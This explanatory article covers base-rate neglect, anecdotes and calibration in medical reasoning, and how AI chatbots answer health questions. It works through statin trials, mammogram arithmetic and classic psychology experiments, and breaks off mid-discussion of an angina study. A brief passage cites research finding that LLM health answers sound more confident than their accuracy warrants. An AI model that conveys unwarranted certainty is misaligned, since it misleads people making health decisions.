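# Base-Rate Neglect, Anecdotes and AI Health Answers

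## What are base rates, anecdotal evidence and calibration?

A base rate is how common a condition or outcome is in a relevant group before anyone knows anything about the individual case. If 1 in 100 women of a certain age has breast cancer, the base rate of breast cancer in that group is 1%. People often give this figure too little weight when they judge a probability, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Many of the standard examples come from medicine, where a single test result or a stranger's story can lead people to overlook the base rate. People now take many health questions to AI chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce written answers. These answers are fluent, but only some include a base rate.

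In an imagined case, a 63-year-old man has just been prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and so reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That evening he reads a forum post by a stranger who took the same tablets for two weeks, had legs so sore that climbing stairs was a struggle, and threw the tablets away, after which the pain went. He asks a chatbot whether statins are safe. It replies that most people tolerate them well, that some people get muscle pain, and that he should speak to his doctor if he is worried. All of this is true, but he still doesn't know whether "some people" means one in five or one in five thousand, or whether those people would have been sore without the drug.

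*Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 trials that compared a statin with a placebo (a dummy pill). Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. Over a median of about four years, 27.1% of the people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on placebo. Sore muscles are very common at that age, whether or not people take a statin. The small excess occurred in the first year of treatment, and even then only about 1 in 15 of the muscle complaints from people on a statin was due to the drug.

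Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas, is a real example of someone like this man. She consults ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026). Her case can't show how many other people do the same, so we need a survey. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these adults, 34% use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 20% to understand lab results.

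Regular use is a little lower. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. It found that 31% use social media for health information that often, and 36% of people who use social media for health say a major reason is to learn from others with the same condition or similar experiences. So both things the man did that evening are common. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, from the company's own count, that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users worldwide asks about healthcare in a given week.

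### Bayes' rule and the positive mammogram

The arithmetic of base rates is easiest to see with a medical test. Two numbers describe how good a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity.

A patient with a positive result wants to know something else: how likely is it that she has the disease? Doctors call this the positive predictive value of the test. Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, is the way to get there from sensitivity and specificity, and it cannot be done without the base rate, which for a disease goes by the name of prevalence. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, write the rule out like this:

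positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Above the division sign are the people who are ill and test positive. Below it is everyone who tests positive, ill or not.

Hoffrage and Koller (2015), in *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, apply the rule to a 52-year-old woman without symptoms who goes for breast screening. The prevalence of breast cancer among such women is 1%, the sensitivity of the mammogram is 80% and its specificity is 90%, so 10% of healthy women get a false alarm. Her mammogram is positive. The chance that she has cancer is

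(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

Most people expect something far higher, including 95 of the 100 American physicians in an early survey, who put it between 70% and 80%.

The same calculation is much easier to follow with numbers of women instead of percentages. Among 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and the mammogram detects 8 of them. Of the 990 women without breast cancer, 99 also test positive. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or 7.5%, have cancer. False positives far outnumber true ones because so many more women don't have the disease.

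Counts of this kind are natural frequencies, which Feufel and colleagues define as frequency counts that preserve base rates. One could also say that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, as do 10 of every 100 women without it. Those are counts too, but they set both groups to the same size and leave out that 10 women have cancer and 990 do not. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a research review by Johnson and Tubau (2015), notes that rival schools of thought agree that counts that lose the group sizes help people little more than percentages do. With natural frequencies, the reader only has to find a part (the women with cancer who tested positive) and a whole (all the women who tested positive).

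A third way to do the sum isolates what the test contributes. A positive result is eight times as likely in a woman with cancer (80%) as in a woman without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, whatever they were before. For the woman of 52, the odds go from 1 to 99 up to 8 to 99, which is again 8 in 107. In a group where 10% have cancer, perhaps women who came in because they had found a lump, the odds would go from 1 to 9 up to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. The mammogram is equally accurate in both cases and only the base rate differs, which is why it matters to pick the group that the patient belongs to.

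The same reasoning applies to a negative result. Of the 1,000 women, 893 test negative: 891 healthy women and the 2 whose cancer the mammogram missed. A woman who was 99% sure she didn't have breast cancer before the mammogram can be 99.78% sure afterwards, probably a smaller change than many women hope for.

The 7.5% is a textbook figure, and a woman recalled after screening should not take it as her own risk. Its inputs come from an American publication of 1982, and Hoffrage and Koller point out that well-run screening programmes now miss fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Even with better numbers, most women with a positive result do not have breast cancer. Feufel and colleagues use a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, and calculate that about 9% of women who test positive have the disease. In a German information brochure that Hoffrage and Koller praise, 60 of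 200 women screened every other year for 20 years have to come back for further examination at some point, and 10 of those 60 turn out to have breast cancer.

### Anecdotes

An anecdote is an account of what happened to one person, offered or taken as evidence about what happens in general. Whether an account is an anecdote therefore depends on how it is used. The stranger's description of sore legs is a medical history when given to a pharmacist, but it becomes an anecdote when the man of 63 reads it and draws a conclusion about his own tablets.

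The post may be accurate that the leg pain started and then stopped, but the man can't learn from it how many other people took the tablets, or how many people who never took them had sore legs in the same weeks. People who had no trouble with their tablets have little reason to write about it. In the trials, 271 of every 1,000 people on a statin had muscle complaints, compared with 266 of every 1,000 on placebo. A story can sway a reader more than figures like these, but it adds almost nothing to them as evidence about cause.

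Anecdotes can still be evidence of cause, but how much a single case is worth depends on the base rate. A handful of cases among people who take a drug is a serious warning if the condition almost never occurs without it, but is to be expected if a quarter of people get the condition anyway. Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, where they explain that case reports and safety surveillance can reveal large effects on rare outcomes but cannot establish cause when the outcome is common or the added risk is moderate.

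Statin labels list many possible side effects, mainly on the basis of weaker evidence from studies without randomisation or blinding. The team checked 66 of these effects against the blinded trials, leaving out muscle problems and diabetes, which earlier work had covered. The trials supported four of the 66: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the composition of urine, and swelling from fluid. Depression, sleep disturbance and cognitive impairment were among those the trials did not support.

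Statins do cause muscle damage, in roughly one extra case for every 10,000 people who take them for a year. A post about muscle damage would be better evidence that the drug was to blame than a post about sore legs, but the man still couldn't learn from it how rare such damage is.

### Calibration

The probabilities so far have come from counting patients, but a forecaster, a doctor or a chatbot can also just state one. We then need to know whether to believe it. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a source is well calibrated, the claims it makes at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In an example with invented numbers, someone collects 340 chatbot answers, each with a stated confidence, and checks them all against good medical sources.

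| Stated confidence | Answers checked | Answers that were right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

This chatbot is well calibrated at 50% and 70% but overconfident at 90%, where a quarter of its answers are wrong instead of a tenth. Nobody could have found this out from a single answer, because even a well-calibrated chatbot is wrong about one in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence.

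Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that an estimate is informative. If a screening service skipped the mammogram and told each of the 1,000 women that her chance of cancer was 1%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because ten of them have cancer, but it would be giving them only the base rate.

Research on how people work with AI also uses "calibration" in another sense. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use "calibrating reliance" to mean matching how far a person follows an AI system to how well it performs. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Well-calibrated confidence should help with that, but a person can see a well-calibrated confidence of 60% and still follow the advice blindly.

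### The chance of illness and the chance that the answer is right

A health answer can contain two different probabilities. Outcome probability is the chance of a health event, such as a side effect, or a disease after a positive test. Answer confidence is the stated or implied chance that the AI's answer is correct.

The mammogram example shows how much a model's confidence in a statement can differ from the chance of disease. A model can attach 95% confidence to the statement that a positive mammogram usually does not mean cancer, and the statement can be right, while the chance of cancer for women with a positive result is 7.5%. If the model is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 statements it makes with that confidence are true. A worried reader who skims the reply could easily make the serious mistake of taking 95% as the chance of cancer.

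An answer can give a figure for either quantity, for both or for neither:

| Figures in the answer | What a woman with a positive mammogram might read |
|---|---|
| Outcome probability only | About 8 of every 107 women with this result have breast cancer. |
| Answer confidence only | This result usually does not mean cancer. Confidence in this statement: 95%. |
| Both | About 8 of every 107 women with this result have breast cancer. Confidence that the true share is below half: 95%. |
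| Neither | This result can be frightening, but it often turns out to be nothing. Your doctor will arrange further tests. |

"Usually" and "often" are verbal probability terms, words used in place of a number, and each can cover a wide range of probabilities. "Usually not cancer" is true when the chance of cancer is 7.5%, and would still be true if it were 40%.

An answer can also convey confidence through its tone, without giving any figures. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found LLMs sounded more confident than their accuracy warranted, and adds that people who look up health information often lack the medical knowledge to check it. An answer without figures may therefore still leave the reader with a strong impression of certainty, even though it is unclear what the certainty is about.

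Someone deciding what to believe has to combine confidence in the answer with the probability of the outcome. Suppose the woman accepts that the statement "usually not cancer" has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, her chance of cancer is 60% (again an invented number). Her overall chance is then 0.95 × 7.5% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 10%. Doubt about the answer has raised her estimate slightly from 7.5%, but she could not have worked out that 7.5% from confidence in the answer, however high.

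Researchers test outcome probabilities by following patients and counting how many fall ill, and they test answer confidence by marking answers right or wrong. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### What it could mean to discard probabilistic reasoning

The worry that AI answers lead people to discard probabilistic reasoning covers three separate possibilities, any of which could happen to the man with the statin.

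The person asking may never receive the base rate. The imagined reply said only "some people", so his reasoning wasn't at fault, since he couldn't weigh a number he didn't have. He also may not notice that the number is missing. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health information call the information at least somewhat helpful, but that is little evidence of whether it included base rates. Checking a large sample of answers would show how often base rates are missing, and the obvious fix is to include them.

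Or suppose the reply does contain both figures, 271 in 1,000 on the drug and 266 in 1,000 on placebo. He understands them but still doesn't take the tablets because of what the stranger on the stairs told him. If that story made him rate his risk far above what the figures support, this is base-rate neglect in the strict sense, because he had the base rate and gave it less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The neglect can also be partial. Someone who learns that prevalence is 1% and lowers her estimate of the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from 80% to 40% has used the base rate, but not enough. To detect base-rate neglect, an experimenter has to give people the base rate and compare their judgements with the correct answer. To show that AI caused it, the experimenter also needs a group who got the same number from another source.

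The remaining possibility is a slower change of habit. After a year of smooth chatbot replies without numbers, the man might stop asking how common things are, even when he isn't using a chatbot. If a surgeon suggested a knee operation, for example, it might not occur to him to ask how many patients are better off afterwards. This would be the most far-reaching of the three if it happened, but it is also the hardest to establish, since someone would have to follow people over months and compare them with similar people who did not use chatbots. The habit of asking could just as well grow stronger if the chatbot gave a base rate every time and he came to expect one.

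## How often do people neglect base rates, and why?

### Engineers, lawyers and a positive test

The first laboratory experiments on base-rate neglect were about occupations rather than medicine. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was 45, a careful and conservative father of four who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

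We can work out how far apart the two groups' answers should be without knowing how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. Like a positive mammogram, his description multiplies the earlier odds by some factor. Both groups read the same description, so that factor cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. This leaves (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or 5.44. If the group told that 30% were engineers gave Jack a 50% chance of being one, the group told 70% should have said about 84%. Averaged over the five descriptions, the actual answers were 50% and 55%.

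The participants knew how to use a base rate. When asked about a man from the hundred without any description of him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. They were also asked about Dick, who was described as 30, married without children, able, popular and likely to do well. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to contain no clue to his profession, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%, which means that even an uninformative description led participants to disregard the base rate.

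In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave physicians and students at Harvard Medical School a medical version of the problem, which Johnson and Tubau reprint. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. A person tests positive, and you know nothing else about them. How likely are they to have the disease? Among 1,000 people, 1 is ill and about 50 of the 999 healthy ones test positive. Even if the test never misses a case, the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 18% of respondents gave this answer, while 45% answered 95%.

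In 2014, Manrai and colleagues asked 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students the same question. Fourteen got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Greenspun (2015) reports that the most common answer was again 95%, given by 27 of the 61, in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, a blog post named after the study. The share of correct answers had risen from 18% to 23% in 36 years, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The first line of the question gave everyone the prevalence.

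### Resemblance, relevance and mix-ups

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. Someone who reads about Jack judges how much he is like an engineer and treats that as the probability that he is one. The number of engineers in the group doesn't affect how much Jack is like an engineer, so they ignore it.

If that is right, judgments of likelihood should follow judgments of similarity whatever the base rates are. The two psychologists tested this with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was orderly and rather dull and had a weakness for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and 114 graduate students in psychology ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be in them. The two average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation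 of 0.97. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though their median guess was that the type of personality test it came from would lead to a correct prediction only 23% of the time.

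Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people also neglect base rates when there is no stereotype to match. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) used a problem about taxis in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones, so the chance that the cab really was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. The median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. About 36% of people gave exactly that figure, and only about 10% came near 41%.

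Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and base their judgment only on the more relevant item. The number of Blue cabs in the city seems to have nothing to do with this cab, whereas the witness saw it. People also treat information as more relevant if it seems to describe a cause of the outcome, even if it isn't about an individual. In another problem, 80% of young adults are married and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Of 100 suicides, 43 would be of single people, but the median answer was 75, which would be right if there were as many single people as married ones.

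On this account, people should use the base rate when it seems relevant to the case, even if the numbers stay the same. Bar-Hillel replaced the cabs with two motors in a pumping station, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to the motor that had caused 15%. The arithmetic is the same as for the cabs, but this time the median answer was 40%, and over 60% of the 39 participants gave a figure between 15% and 80%. People took the breakdown record into account because it is a fact about a particular motor. Across seven other problems built on this principle, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, which suggests that people use a base rate that seems relevant but don't always give it the right weight.

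A simpler possibility is that people mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance of illness after a positive result. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey, lists this as a frequent mistake among doctors, as does *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, a trial of two ways of teaching medical students. People who make this mistake would give the sensitivity as their answer, and the 95 physicians who put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80% were close to the test's sensitivity of 80%.

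The physicians who answered 95% to the Casscells problem may have made a related mistake. The question didn't give the test's sensitivity, but anyone who took "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false would arrive at 95%. Misunderstanding a technical term isn't quite the same as neglecting a base rate, though the effect on a patient given that answer would be much the same. But a mix-up can't explain people's answers about the motors, because most people didn't mistake the device's accuracy for the answer, even though that mistake is as easy to make as it is with the witness's accuracy.

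Limited attention could also explain base-rate neglect, though Bar-Hillel's evidence goes against the simple form of this explanation. A full calculation is hard work, and a reader might lose track of the base rate among the other numbers. If so, making the base rate more prominent or giving people a reason to concentrate should help. But most of Bar-Hillel's participants already had a reason to concentrate, because they were sitting a university entrance exam. In earlier versions of the cab problem, it also made no difference whether the base rate came before or after the witness's testimony.

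A wrong mental model of the problem, one that leaves out the base rate, fits these results better. In an experiment by Lyon and Slovic that Bar-Hillel describes, people chose between arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone even though the correct argument, that both mattered, was on the same page, so they had seen the base rate and decided that it didn't count.

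### Changing the numbers instead of the people

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, thought psychologists were wrong to conclude from people's mistakes with percentages that they can't reason as Bayes' rule requires. People may be able to do so when the information comes in another form, just as a pocket calculator that gives nonsense for binary numbers can still multiply ordinary digits. Percentages only became common in the nineteenth century. Before that, people learned how often things happened by encountering them one case at a time.

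Their example is an old physician in a society without writing. Over her lifetime she has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Of those 10, 8 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 who were not ill. A new patient comes in with the symptom. The numbers are nearly those of the mammogram example, but the physician can skip the formula with percentages. The chance that he has the disease is

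8 ÷ (8 + 95) = 8 ÷ 103 ≈ 7.8%

She doesn't need to multiply anything, because the number 8 is already 80% of 1% of 1,000. Those two counts are all she needs. She can even forget that only 10 in 1,000 had the disease, because the 8 already reflects how few people were ill. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that it is perfectly rational for her to neglect the base rate. Neglecting it would be a bad mistake if she had instead examined 100 ill people and 100 healthy ones, because she would have counted 80 ill people and about 10 healthy people with the symptom, and concluded that the new patient was almost certainly ill.

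Across a range of problems, participants who got percentages solved about 16% and those who got natural frequencies solved nearly half. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians in their earlier work also did better with frequencies, getting the right answer in 46% of cases, compared with 10% with percentages.

Cosmides and Tooby got the largest effect, with 72% correct on a frequency version of the Casscells problem. Some of the improvement over the original 18% must be due to a clearer question, so the common comparison between the two figures isn't quite fair. They also told people that the test catches every case and that the 1,000 Americans in the problem were chosen by lottery, and explained what a false positive was.

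Psychologists then argued for years about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind evolved a special ability to reason about countable things, which percentages don't trigger. Others thought that counts help only because they show which groups are contained within others, a structure called nested sets. If so, any wording that makes the groups clear should help, even without counts.

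Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer point out in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that an evolved ability should work automatically, while picking out nested sets takes analytical thought. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, which counts against the evolutionary view.

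In 2017 McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of the many experiments that had compared percentages with natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, in these combined results, 4% of people solved a problem of this kind when it was given in percentages, and 24% when it was given in natural frequencies. Even with the better format, 76% of people didn't get the right answer, including doctors and medical students, according to *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*.

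To find out what those people were doing wrong, Weber and colleagues gave two problems each to 180 university students, most of whom were training to be mathematics teachers, and asked them to write down every step. When a problem used natural frequencies, 49% of the students converted the counts to percentages to solve it. In a problem about heroin addiction, 9% of the students who did this got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Some students who were given percentages converted them to counts, and 53% of them were right.

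The researchers attribute this to schooling. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and many seem to feel that working with plain counts isn't proper mathematics. But the students chose their own method, so the more able ones may simply have been more likely to pick counts. The format also made little difference in the other problem, about drunk drivers, where 22% were right with frequencies and 19% with percentages.

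These experiments score answers only as right or wrong, so the 76% includes people who made mistakes other than neglecting the base rate. Johnson and Tubau note that people often make the opposite mistake and give the base rate itself as their answer.

### Koehler's objection

By the 1990s many psychologists treated base-rate neglect as an established fact. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the field had overstated it. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that how much depends on the task. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rate is a better guide than their other information. Even in the experiment with the engineers and lawyers, the gap between 50% and 55% was larger than chance would explain.

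Koehler also doubted that the answer experimenters treated as correct was always correct. Bayes' rule gives the correct result only if its assumptions hold, and researchers seldom checked that participants shared them. In Jack's case, much depends on whether his description was drawn at random, as Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had already stressed in *Presentation and Content*. If you suspect that somebody picked the description because Jack sounds like an engineer, setting aside the 30% is no longer a mistake.

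Outside the laboratory, there is often no agreed base rate. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a commentary published with Koehler's article, describes going for an HIV test in Frankfurt and wondering what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test detected 99% of infections and gave a false alarm in 0.5% of uninfected men. Out of 10,000 men, about 2 infected men and 50 uninfected men would test positive, so a man with a positive result would have about a 4% chance of being infected. But a German man also belongs to other groups, by age, city or way of life, each with its own rate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group to use. In a group where 0.2% of men were infected, the same result would mean a chance of 20 in 70, or 29%.

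Some researchers thought the older research was still worth keeping. In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), Thomsen and Borgida accepted much of the critique but defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard for judging them. Other critics pointed out that people who learn a base rate from long experience don't always use it well either.

Part of the disagreement is over what to compare the results with. An answer of 55% refutes the claim that people ignore base rates completely, but it is far below the 84% that Bayes' rule requires. Koehler's point about assumptions is strong for the Jack problem, where participants had to trust a slightly odd story, but weaker for problems like the mammogram one, which states every number the calculation needs. Someone who answers 75% to that problem is wrong by a factor of ten, whatever their goals are.

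### Surgeons and a wrist scan

Koehler asked for research closer to real decisions, and a recent study of surgeons partly meets that request. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave eight short cases to an international network of bone and joint surgeons, 142 of whom answered at least one.

In one case a patient has a sore wrist after a fall. From the examination, the surgeon puts the chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, at only 5%. A CT scan then shows a possible fracture. The scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. Among 2,000 such patients, 100 have a fracture and the scan picks up 85 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 475 of the 1,900 who have none. So 85 of the 560 patients with a positive scan have a fracture, which is about 15%. The surgeons chose between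 four answers:

| Answer, in brief | Surgeons who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trust the scan over the clinical impression | 16 (11%) |
| Consider both, but rely more on the scan | 34 (24%) |
| Combine both, since the scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain | 76 (54%) |
| A fracture is still unlikely, at around 15% | 16 (11%) |

Parisien and colleagues count the 50 surgeons who trusted the scan or relied on it as showing base-rate neglect. If those surgeons acted on the scan alone, about 24 of every 28 patients they treated for a fracture wouldn't have one. But it would be unfair to say that only 11% reasoned correctly. The answer most surgeons chose is true, and because they weren't asked for a number, we can't tell whether they had a 15% chance of a fracture in mind or a 60% chance.

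A case with a very high base rate gives a clearer result. In this case, a surgeon is 99% sure that a piece of bone has died, but a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity comes back negative. Among 10,000 such patients, 9,900 have dead bone, and 495 of them test negative. Of the 100 with living bone, 95 test negative. After a negative test, the chance that the bone is dead is therefore still 495 in 590, or 84%. Only 37 of 131 surgeons called that chance high, while half called it moderate and 29 thought it low or unlikely.

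The surgeons did much better on a case about identical twins whose knee scans looked the same. One twin had hurt his knee in a football match three days before, and the other had a desk job and months of slowly worsening pain. Half of the surgeons chose the most Bayesian answer, that the same scan means different things in the two men. Parisien and colleagues admit that the case made the contrast unusually obvious. The result also fits Bar-Hillel's account, because a twisted knee is an obvious cause of a torn cartilage, so its relevance was easy to see.

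Surgeons with more years in practice did no better, and a surgeon's answer to one case poorly predicted their answers to the rest. Most of the sample worked in academic hospitals and had volunteered for research, so Parisien and colleagues expect ordinary surgeons to do somewhat worse.

### Partial or complete neglect?

An average may not show whether people give a base rate too little weight or none at all. The 55% in the engineers experiment might mean that everyone adjusted a little, or that a few people adjusted fully and the rest not at all. Answers to the Casscells problem look more like a split, since 45% of respondents gave an answer that left out the prevalence entirely and 18% got it right. In the cab problem and its variations, up to 70% of people gave the witness's accuracy as their answer. But most people combined the two numbers in the motors problem.

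People often ignore base rates completely, but how often depends heavily on the problem. They are most likely to do so when the numbers are percentages, the evidence seems to be about the specific person or cab, and the base rate seems to describe the population in general. A positive test result in a healthy-looking patient meets all three conditions. People give the base rate more weight when they can see it as a cause, and they use it well when they have no other information. Koehler was right that neglect is not a fixed habit, but the errors that remain in the medical problems are large enough to change what a doctor would do.

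Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were given the base rate. Bar-Hillel reports that Hammerton left it out of a similar problem in 1973 and that the participants showed no sign of noticing.

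## When does one person's story outweigh the statistics?

A single story can sway people who have good reason to discount it. *Biased sampling*, a web summary by Changing Minds, describes a 1980 experiment in which Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people an account of a woman's hard life on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was. The warning that she was atypical made little difference, and readers who received it still let her story influence their opinion of welfare recipients in general.

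It is hard to say how wrong they were, because even an atypical case shows something about how welfare can work. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning From False Stories* by using stories that were worthless as evidence. They asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had a good opinion of various imaginary companies, and rewarded accuracy. Without any information, the best guess was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story supporting it. In half the cases, they learned afterwards that the verdict concerned a different company, so they should have gone back to 50%. In those cases, their guesses were still off by about 1 percentage point on average after a verdict alone, and by about 4 points after a verdict with a story.

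Four points is a small error, but these people knew for certain that the story was irrelevant. Warning them before they read it didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, people were slightly more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict (42 versus 38 on a 100-point scale), even though their guesses were worse. Those who said they had ignored the story still shifted their guesses by about 1 point.

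### A failed case from a successful trial

Patients often come across a story alongside figures that do apply to them. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation using a fictional trial of vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches, a treatment chosen because it sounded plausible and few people had strong views about it. In the fictional trial, the injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients.

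Some participants read only this. Others also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches, tiredness and poor concentration continued after her injection, so that she couldn't play with her daughter or read to her. Jamie had no side effects and was one of the 12.7% of patients for whom the injections didn't work, so her story added nothing to what the figures already showed.

Even so, people who read about Jamie judged the injections less effective than people who saw only the figures did, and were less willing to try them or give them to a child. This first experiment had 431 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, and a second experiment also ended up with 431. In the second, the researchers told the figures-only group explicitly that the injections had failed for 12.7% of patients. The gap remained, which suggests that Jamie's story did more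 than remind people that the treatment sometimes fails.

A success story had no comparable effect. In another version, Jamie's headaches improved, but people who read this with the figures were no keener on the injections than people who read only the figures. When participants read one success story and one failure story, the success didn't reliably cancel out the failure. A success story without figures made people about as favourable towards the injections as the trial result did, but they knew that Jamie had been in a trial and may have assumed that other patients did well too.

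Participants may have used Jamie's story only because the researchers gave it to them, since people in ordinary conversation assume that what they hear is relevant. Line and colleagues reject this explanation because the success story from the same researchers had no effect. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Someone who knows that the injections worked for 873 of 1,000 patients expects to hear about a success, and may well wonder why a researcher picked one of the 127 failures.

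The fourth experiment, with 1,408 people, switched to real healthcare and used stories from real patients. It covered epidurals for pain in labour, the hormonal IUD (a contraceptive device that sits in the womb) and a test for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. One woman had pain for two months after getting her IUD, felt depressed and anxious, and had it taken out after seven months. Participants read her story and then a detailed leaflet, which stated that 998 of every 1,000 women with the device do not become pregnant in the first year.

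| Experiment | People | Change in judged effectiveness after a bad story | Change in willingness to try the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (B-12) | 431 | −1.71 | −0.70 |
| Second (B-12) | 431 | −1.33 | −0.43 (could be zero) |
| Third (B-12) | 1,539 | −1.49 | −1.23 |
| Fourth (real healthcare) | 1,408 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not points on the questionnaire. They show the direction and rough size of the effect, but not how many people changed their minds. Line and colleagues think their results probably understate the power of anecdotes, because people looking into a treatment usually come across several bad stories. They may be right, but the effect was much smaller in the fourth experiment, where people had a proper leaflet and judged treatments that many of them already knew.

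It is also less clear that anyone in the fourth experiment made a mistake. The woman's story was about pain and low mood, not pregnancy, so a reader could accept that the IUD is extremely effective and still decide against it. The leaflet listed side effects, but a list conveys little of what seven bad months are like. The story gave no reason to think the IUD was worse at preventing pregnancy, so judging it less effective would be a mistake, but the measured fall in judged effectiveness was small and the true fall could be close to zero.

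### Can a picture of the numbers reduce the effect?

In the third experiment, half the participants also saw an icon array, a grid of 100 small figures coloured blue for patients who benefited from the treatment and green for those who did not. For people who read about Jamie, the researchers circled one figure to make clear that she was part of the trial.

The icon array improved people's judgments overall, raising the injections' judged effectiveness by 1.02 units. Jamie's story lowered it by 1.49 units, whether or not people had seen the array. By these estimates, someone who got both the array and the story would judge the injections less effective than someone who had read only the percentage.

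Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*. They asked prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and travellers at Detroit's airport to imagine having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Bypass surgery would cure 75% of patients but is a major operation. Balloon angioplasty, which widens an artery from inside, would cure only 50%, but patients go home within two days.

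Everyone also read short accounts from imaginary patients. Ubel's slide presentation, *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, describes two versions. In one, three bypass patients were cured and one was not, which matches the 75%. In the other, one was cured and one was not, which makes the bypass cure rate look like 50%. Both versions had the same balloon stories, one success and one failure.

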